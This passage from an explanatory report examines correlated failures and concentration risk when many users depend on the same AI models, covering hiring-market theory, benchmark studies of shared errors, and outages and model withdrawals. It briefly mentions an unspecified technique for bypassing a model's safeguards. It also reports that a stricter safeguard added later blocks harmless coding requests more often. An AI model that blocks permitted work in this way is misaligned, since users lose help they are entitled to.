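- In about one week in eleven, a flaw appears that gives each hospital an 11% chance of failing. In every other week, nothing fails.

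In both patterns, the expected number of failures is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.3. Under the first, all the country's hospitals fail together about once in twenty years. Under the second, a bad week means about eleven failures and hardly ever more than twenty, which neighbouring hospitals could largely cope with.

Lenders face the same difficulty. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) considered 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default and a correlation of 1/6 with every other. They calculated how many defaults a lender should prepare for if it wants the actual number to be higher no more than 1% of the time. The answer can be anywhere from 2 to 55, depending on how likely larger groups of borrowers are to default together, which those two figures don't determine. A standard model gives 29.

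In that standard model, stronger correlation can even make lending look safer. With a correlation of 1/6, a lender who accepts being unprepared 10% of the time has to prepare for five defaults. If the correlation rises to 1/2, the same lender needs to prepare for none, but the number for the worst 1% of cases rises from 29 to 57. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a shared AI model is safe. Estimating the worst case requires knowing how failures would spread, as well as how often pairs of users have failed together.

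### When sharing makes the average worse too

So far, sharing a better model has bought fewer failures on average at the price of a worse worst case. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing can lower average quality as well, even when nothing breaks down. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones, and the name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Their model has four premises:

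- Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see.
- Each firm relies on a ranking of the candidates, either from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm that a single company sells. Both kinds of ranking contain mistakes.
- The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, who are equally good. The two evaluators make their mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms exactly the same list.
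- The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and candidates accept any offer.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on the list. If both use evaluators, the evaluators will often prefer different people, and then each firm gets its first choice.

To explain why this can help, Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee with two posts to fill. It could hire the top two people on its list, or hire the first and meet the next day to rank the remaining candidates again. Meeting again is better if, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The result needs this condition and one other, that a firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more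 likely to have left a good candidate behind.

If a firm's rival uses an evaluator, the firm does better with the algorithm, which is more accurate and still independent of the rival's ranking. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm would gain accuracy by using it too but lose independence. The evaluator is then better if the algorithm is only slightly more accurate, and the algorithm is better if it is nearly perfect.

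Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm with an evaluator does better when its rival uses one too, so two firms with evaluators do better than two firms with the algorithm. If the algorithm is now made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would still be better off without it.

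Some numbers make this easier to see. Let three candidates be worth £200,000, £100,000 and nothing to whoever hires them. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
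|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | £124,100 | £122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £127,700 | £123,600 |

In either column, the firm gains by using the algorithm. But when both firms use it, each gets £123,600, down from £124,100 when both used evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

The loss here is under half a percent, and it arises only if the algorithm's success rate is between about 59.3% and 60.5%. If the rate were lower, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and if it were higher, they would be better off sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show modest losses, about 4% in one and far less in another with three firms. In some models of ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

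The paradox also depends on competition, since only one firm can hire the best candidate. When two hospitals use the same model to read scans, a correct diagnosis at one doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis at the other. A more accurate shared model still improves their average results, and the danger is in the worst case, when the model fails at both hospitals at once. The hiring result applies better to lenders pursuing the same borrowers or traders pursuing the same bargains. A later section covers herding among traders.

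### How large can the loss be?

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the loss could get in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value, and that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

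The proof compares the candidates hired in the best arrangement with those hired when each firm acts in its own interest. Suppose at least half the value in the best arrangement comes from candidates whom other firms would already have taken when firms act selfishly. Those candidates still get hired, so their value is not lost. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from candidates who would still be available, and firms could get at least that much, on average, by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

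Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", which seems too generous. They guarantee that at least half the value is kept, but that still allows a very large loss, and they construct a case where nearly half is lost. The guarantee also weakens if the advice is biased. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth. The small losses in the worked examples are a better reason for optimism.

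Firms can also avoid some of the loss by considering how their rivals will use the shared list. In these models, each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate available. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has firms decide at the same time whom to interview, and finds that total welfare can improve drastically when they act strategically instead of just following the algorithm's recommendation. A firm that expects its rivals to pursue the top candidates may do better by interviewing people lower on the list.

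### What happens to the applicants

Independent judgement becomes more valuable to employers when there are many firms, but a shared algorithm also has advantages for applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which each firm sets a minimum score and makes an offer to everyone above it. Applicants then accept the offer they like best. Either all firms use one shared score for each applicant, or each makes its own independent estimate.

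When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one score above the minimum to get a job, so only their best score matters. A weaker applicant might beat a stronger one a quarter of the time on a single score. But if a great many firms score both, each will get very lucky somewhere, and the stronger applicant's best score will almost always be higher, provided extreme errors are rare enough. So as the number of firms grows, they collectively hire almost exactly the best people, even if each firm's judgement is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. If the firms share a score, one unlucky result shuts an applicant out of all of them, however many there are.

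Peng and Garg point out that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work if the number of jobs is fixed. With 1,000 applicants for 500 jobs, 500 people miss out whether employers share an algorithm or use separate ones. The shared algorithm changes which people miss out, excluding some strong applicants and letting in some weaker ones.

Applicants who do well on the shared score get offers from every firm. In the mathematical model, which assumes that applicants' preferences are spread evenly across firms, everyone who is hired gets their first choice. Even in simulations where many applicants wanted the same firms, those hired got jobs they liked better, on average, when firms shared an algorithm. For some strong applicants, a shared algorithm raises both the chance of getting their favourite job and the chance of getting no job at all, so whether they should welcome it depends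 on how much risk they can bear.

A shared score also removes the advantage of applying to many places. When each college judges applicants independently, every extra application is another chance to get lucky, which favours people who can afford more of them. Peng and Garg cite 2021–22 figures from the Common App, a service for applying to American colleges, showing that students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Differences in how many applications students submit also make independent judgement less useful to colleges, because a weaker student who applies widely can displace a stronger one who doesn't.

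These benefits depend on the algorithm's errors being random. Peng and Garg note that their results don't address the danger of a shared algorithm spreading racial or socioeconomic bias. An algorithm that consistently marks down certain people, like the applicants with career gaps in the earlier example, harms them even if the total number of people hired stays the same.

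## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Researchers have found, across hundreds of language models (foundation models that read and write text), that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models rather than the questions, and they know little about how often it causes real users to fail together.

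### Failing the same people

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can still be hired by another, unless every employer makes the same mistake. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call wrongful rejection by every employer "systemic failure", although it harms the applicant and need not disrupt any larger system. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently.

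If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, all three would be expected to fail the same 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three actually fail the same 3%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 30.

The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the systems are. The number of people failed by all three can't exceed the number failed by the most accurate one, so the ratio can't exceed 100 if each system has a 10% error rate, but could reach 10,000 if each has a 1% error rate.

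Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all eleven test datasets, the three systems failed together more often than independence would predict. Their figures give ratios from about 3 to about 260. Two of the datasets show why the range is so wide:

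| | Faces (RAFDB) | Speech (FLUENT) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of the three systems | 28%, 34%, 39% | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% |
| All three fail, if independent | 3.8% | 0.004% |
| All three fail, observed | 15.2% | 1% |
| Ratio | 4 | 260 |
| Share of the best system's errors that both others also made | 54% | 53% |

The ratio is 65 times as large for speech, mainly because the speech systems are so accurate. A person failed by the best system would have had about the same chance of getting help from the other two in either case.

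Toups and colleagues found that improving one company's system did little for the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's text system became more accurate on one dataset. It fixed 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 cases that the other two were already getting wrong. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both competing systems got wrong made up 27% of a system's errors but only 10% of the errors it fixed. Those cases may simply have been harder, a possibility that complicates most research on the subject.

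### Giving the same wrong answer

Two systems can give the same person different wrong answers. One might recommend ten times the right dose of a drug, and the other a tenth of the right dose. The hospitals in the earlier example ran out of one antidote because all the doctors had been given the same wrong recommended dose.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards. On the one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair gave the same answer on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions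 with four options each. The average pair there agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. These figures are adjusted for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as the models' underlying design. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on Helm. On Helm, two strong models from rival companies would therefore typically share more errors than two average models from the same company.

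Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn agreed suspiciously often, giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which also takes account of how confident each model is:

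similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes fell on random questions and random wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, they would both be right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, they exceed expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

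They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and many are small ones that anyone can download, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's best systems.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, reported a similar trend among models acting as traders. Seven models responded to 64 situations that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and in recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers estimated how strongly each model usually traded on the gap, subtracted the trading this predicted, and compared the remainder between the two models in each of the 21 possible pairs. The remainders were more alike in pairs with higher scores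 on general capability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

This is weaker evidence against a company effect than it sounds. The models came from four companies, with no more than two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The leftover trading need not be a mistake, since a trader may have good reasons to respond to a trend. The study shows that capable models behaved alike, and it is reasonable to suspect that they would also make similar mistakes.

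### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Strong models make mistakes mostly on questions that are hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked, so two strong models are likely to miss the same questions even if they have no connection to each other.

Suppose the three systems with 10% error never fail on the easiest 80% of cases, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing on any of the other 20%. Each system still fails 10% of the time overall. But all three fail on one in eight of the hard cases, or 2.5% of all cases, which gives a ratio of 25. That is close to the ratio of 30 in the first example, even though these systems share no flaw.

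A faulty answer key can be even more misleading. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, two perfect models would both score 97% and agree on every supposed mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a widely used test, all of which the 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

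Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, so difficulty of the kind in the 80/20 example does not inflate their figures. Tempting wrong answers still inflate them. For example, people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, even when they answer independently.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards using a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together:

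probability of a correct response = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

*θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models that had looked very similar agreed slightly less than expected.

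In a second experiment, however, the same method missed similarities that were probably there. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found hardly any excess agreement, but it emerged as they added models from other companies. If all the models being compared make the same mistake, the question just looks hard, and only a comparison with other models reveals the shared error. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

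Jo and colleagues found better evidence of real similarity between models on Hugging Face. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to which subjects the models were good at. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or were all so similar that the method could not detect the similarity.

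Comparing models with people can partly separate shared blind spots from cases that are simply hard. A case that people find easy but every model gets wrong suggests a shared blind spot. Ten people had labelled each image in one of the facial emotion datasets that Toups and colleagues used. The three systems failed together more often on images the labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone agreed about. A separate test compared two AI systems with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On images that both dermatologists had diagnosed correctly, the systems made no more joint errors than would be expected if their errors were independent. On images that both dermatologists had got wrong, the systems' results still coincided more often than independence would produce, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the overlap. The dermatologists'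 own errors overlapped even more than the AI systems' did.

Faulty answer keys don't explain everything either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. By the variance formula, averaging thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 is only about as good as averaging 1.65 independent ones. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing them barely changed the results. The models also tended to err in the same direction, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain, since it would make errors larger but not all too high or all too low.

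*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for tempting wrong answers more directly. It compared 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI). For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. This correction may also remove some real similarity if all 38 models share a misconception.

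| Study | What it counts | Allowance for hard or badly marked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | People whom every system fails | None beyond the systems' error rates |
| Toups and colleagues | People whom every system fails | None in the main result, with separate checks against human judgements |
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Removes the effect of difficulty on joint failure, but not tempting answers or faulty keys |
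| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts | A separate check, which found only slightly more similarity on harder questions |
| Tieman and Markou | Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | Estimates how tempting the wrong answers are, but not how difficulty affects joint failure |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Errors in numerical estimates | An audit of the answers, and an adjustment for the size of the quantity |
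| Ross and colleagues | Trading that the price gap doesn't explain | Not applicable, since there are no marked answers |

The check by Goel and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that difficulty is not a significant confounder, because their measure still assumes that mistakes fall on random questions. Jo and colleagues found that changing this assumption greatly reduced the similarity the measure had detected. It is fairly safe to say that models from different companies share many wrong answers, but it is much less certain how many they share beyond what the questions themselves would produce.

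When every system fails the same person, the right remedy depends on the reason, even though the reason may not matter to that person. A more varied set of models might correct errors caused by a shared blind spot, but not errors on cases that are hard for any model.

### When there is no right answer

Requests for a story or a metaphor have no correct answer, so models' responses to them need some other basis for comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 responses each to a range of open-ended requests, then picked the 50 most similar responses to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each had an entirely distinct manner.

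Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that about 22 models would have contributed if the models had been indistinguishable, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete sameness. They also object that Jiang and colleagues judged similarity in meaning by comparing responses to one request with responses to unrelated ones, a standard by which any two sensible answers to the same question would look alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that gave different ideas to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still counted as highly similar. Pairs in the original study counted as highly similar two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

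Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from fifteen newer models, and about 80% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they make it now. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) does compare models with people, in games where players can benefit from matching one another's choices. When there was no reward for matching, language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett on creative tasks.

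This similarity may be bad for culture, but it is a poor predictor of shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured how similar in meaning the 38 models' responses to open-ended requests were. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that pairs of models with more similar responses were no more likely to give the same wrong answers on the benchmarks.

A different kind of similarity, in how models arrange their words, did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured it by compressing pairs of responses together, much as a computer shrinks a file. Two texts that arrange their words in similar ways shrink more than two that don't, even if their vocabulary is much the same. Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest, at about −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning.

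### Why rival models might agree

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since developers all draw on the public internet. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by training simple models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, they trained all the models on the same sample of records. In the other, they gave each model its own sample from the same source. Sharing a sample generally led the models to make wrong predictions about the same people more often, even though their average accuracy was almost the same.

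Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers built on CLIP, a foundation model from OpenAI, had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities, the opposite of what they expected. Their explanation is that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied set. If so, building on the same model can reduce shared errors when the alternative is training everyone's models on the same narrow data.

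Models may also share mistakes because some are trained on others' output. A company can save money by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and its model may pick up the stronger model's mistakes. The near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 suggest some hidden connection, but it could equally be a common base model or common data. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out copying within a company but not between companies. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation contributes to the similarity they found, but they did not test for it. If copying is a cause, a new model's unusual mistakes should turn up in rivals released later, but none of these studies looked for that pattern.

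Models may also be converging because developers compete on the same benchmarks and train their models to give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with extra training in following instructions. This fits that explanation, but it also fits distillation, because developers often use other models' answers in that stage of training.

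Competition over benchmarks does not seem to fully explain why models are alike, since they also resemble each other outside the benchmarks. The compression measure came from ordinary chat requests, yet it predicted errors on ten unrelated tests. Kim and colleagues also found shared errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the deviations from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because each comparison subtracts the same human rating from both models' scores. Any oddity in the human's judgement therefore looks like an error that the models share.

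Better models may learn more of the same facts about the world, and with them the same plausible misconceptions. This would explain why accuracy predicts agreement between rival companies' models, but so would training on more of the same data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train capable models that differ in only one respect at a time. Bommasani and colleagues could do that with small models in 2022, but hardly anyone outside the largest companies could afford to do it with leading systems today.

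### From benchmarks to ordinary use

Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate a labour market. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked people at random. But random selection is a poor baseline, because some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and any sensible employer would have rejected them.

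In another simulation, which used human ratings of how well each applicant fitted each job, employers did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. These models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Of the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all used the same model. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, although the simulation involved only 30 applicants and 15 employers.

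Diversity did help in a different setting, in which Tieman and Markou had groups of five models answer benchmark questions by majority vote. Groups selected for differences on the compression measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. The gain was small, which they attribute partly to how little diversity there was to choose from.

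Ross and colleagues let models trade a single asset in a simulated market, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary news, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of the trading grew. The researchers then gave every model a stream of comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When the models did all the trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The models' tendency to act alike had steadied the market when the information was good, but it drove the price off course when they were all misled. Each run used copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show that models from different companies would fail together. The models were also following explicit instructions, so their mistakes don't necessarily reveal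 a flaw in their own judgement.

None of this research tracks language models' failures in real organisations. Toups and colleagues came closest, because they tested systems that companies were selling, but they too used standard datasets. In practice, firms give their models different instructions and documents.

A benchmark result also can't be used as the correlation *r* in the variance formula, because a benchmark gives every model the same questions, whereas two hospitals see different patients. Suppose the models at both hospitals tend to mistake a rare lung disease for asthma. In most weeks neither hospital has a patient with the disease, and when one does, the other usually doesn't. But if a new virus began to cause the same symptoms, both models would start to fail in the same week, along with every other model that had the same weakness.

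## What happens when an AI model that many people depend on becomes unavailable?

People who have lost access to an AI model have so far mostly switched to another one or waited a few hours. Even when a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026, the known effects were interrupted work and a rush to find substitutes. The effects might be much worse for an organisation that had built a model into an essential service and no longer employed anyone who could do the work without it.

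### From the application to the chip

When a doctor uses an AI tool to summarise a patient's notes, the request depends on several companies' systems, and the doctor gets no summary if any of them fails. The model company answers the request, but its model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider such as Amazon. The request may also travel through a network company such as Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks and speeds up their traffic.

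Few companies supply each layer. As noted earlier, Trout and colleagues estimate that the top three model companies account for over 80% of deployments, and the top three cloud providers for roughly 60% of agents' computing. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about AI in banks and other regulated firms, considers the infrastructure even more concentrated than the models. By Trout and colleagues' estimates, cloud computing is less concentrated than models, but Shelby's description fits chips, since Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones.

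A break at the bottom of the chain could affect almost everyone, but more slowly than a failure at a cloud provider, which takes effect in seconds. If TSMC's factories stopped production, existing chips would keep working and models would stay available. But companies would struggle to add capacity or replace worn-out chips, and shortages would build up over months.

### Users and dependence

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries more than half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than 10%. Most users could presumably manage without AI for a day.

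Figures for businesses need the same caution. Shelby cites a survey of British financial firms, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, in which about three quarters of firms already used AI. But foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. The other systems, such as a bank's own fraud detector, may keep working when ChatGPT goes down. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, though very few were fully autonomous.

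Dependence on AI has probably grown since then. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and that only one in five businesses surveyed had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Neither figure measures what would happen if the AI became unavailable. One hospital might use a model to draft letters and another to decide where to send ambulances, but a survey would count both as users.

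Shelby argues that rules on trustworthy AI don't settle this either. A system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still be a serious liability if an essential service depends on it and the staff have never practised working without it.

### Outages, retirements and bankruptcies

Most interruptions are technical faults that last hours. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells a coding assistant called Copilot that lets users choose between models from several companies. On 16 July 2026, a fault at an outside model provider caused errors for people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that the fault lasted about four and a half hours, with 1.4% of requests failing on average and 30.85% at the worst point. Users could avoid the problem by picking another model or letting Copilot pick one.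 The same model had another fault two weeks later, which GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) also attributes to the provider.

Such faults seem to be getting more common. *AI Outages Jumped 750% in a Year*, a blog post by a company that advises businesses on IT, cites an analysis by the internet-testing firm Ookla of 3.72 million user reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Days with a major disruption to at least one of the four rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this rise may only reflect more people noticing and reporting problems.

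A failure in shared infrastructure can take down several services at once. On 18 November 2025, a configuration error at Cloudflare disrupted about 20% of global web traffic, according to Cockroach Labs, which sells databases designed to survive such failures. TechRadar lists ChatGPT and X among the services affected. The fault lay between OpenAI's models and their users, so the models themselves could have been working normally. A backup model would not have helped a company that reached both models through Cloudflare.

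Three weeks earlier, a configuration fault in Microsoft's cloud had spread to Outlook, Microsoft 365 and Xbox. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites an estimate by the software company Splunk that the world's 2,000 largest companies each lose an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages. That figure covers every kind of computer failure, so it doesn't measure the cost of losing access to AI.

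Cloudflare ruled out a hack as the cause of its outage. A cyberattack on a model company could look the same to users at first, but recovery would probably take longer because the company would have to be sure the intruders were gone before restoring the model.

Models also become unavailable when companies retire them. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on 1 September, including four versions of Claude, and named a replacement for each. A month is long enough for a programmer to try out the new model, but it may be too short for a hospital that has to retest a system before using it on patients.

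Software that nobody maintains can still be calling a model when it is retired. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 stopped accepting requests on 15 June 2026. Programs that still called them received errors and were not switched automatically to a newer model, as Claude Marketplaces (2026) warned that day. OpenAI caused a bigger upset in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew older models without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that suddenly removing models "that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake".

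The effects of insolvency would be harder to predict. A bankrupt company's model might be its most valuable asset, so whoever took over would have a reason to keep it running. But each answer costs money to produce, and a cloud provider that hadn't been paid could refuse to supply more computing power. Several AI companies might also get into trouble at once, because investors who lost faith in one could well stop funding the others.

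If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, anyone with enough computing power can keep running a copy after the company that made it closes, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

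Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. It disputed that the technique was dangerous but complied with the controls.

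Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which access returned:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for some US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Back |

Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Buying a model through a cloud provider can help when Anthropic's own servers fail, but it could not help with an order that covered the model itself.

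Many people had an easy substitute because Anthropic's other models remained available. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from Copilot on the day of the order and told users that Claude Opus 4.8 and other models still worked. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), by the website software company Cosmic, describes workflows that switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and stayed on it after Fable returned unless the customer changed them back.

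Other users switched to competitors' models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to bring in rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, became the third most popular among its users on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Kilo sells access to MiniMax M3, so it had an interest in advertising the switch, and the ranking doesn't show how many of those users had come from Fable.

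No further harm has been documented, and nobody appears to have measured the effects of the interrupted work, which may have been considerable for some users. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months. A company partway through a similar project on 12 June would have had to finish with a weaker model or wait for an unknown length of time.

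An equally capable rival took longer to arrive. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after the government allowed it. By 12 July, the software developer Simon Willison considered one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, clearly in the same class as Fable (Willison, 2026), but Fable had already been back for eleven days. The same government influenced when both models reached the public, so having accounts with both companies protected a customer less than it might seem.

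European companies drew this conclusion quickly. The G7 summit and the VivaTech technology fair both took place in France in the week after the order of 12 June, and *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Europe's independence in AI as the obsession at both. In *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* (Marchandon), executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software firm ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. This protects them from a single government's orders, though using a Chinese model could expose them to orders from China's government.

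Fable was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a stricter safeguard, which blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some users who thought their access had returned would therefore still get some answers from the substitute.

### The outages of November 2026

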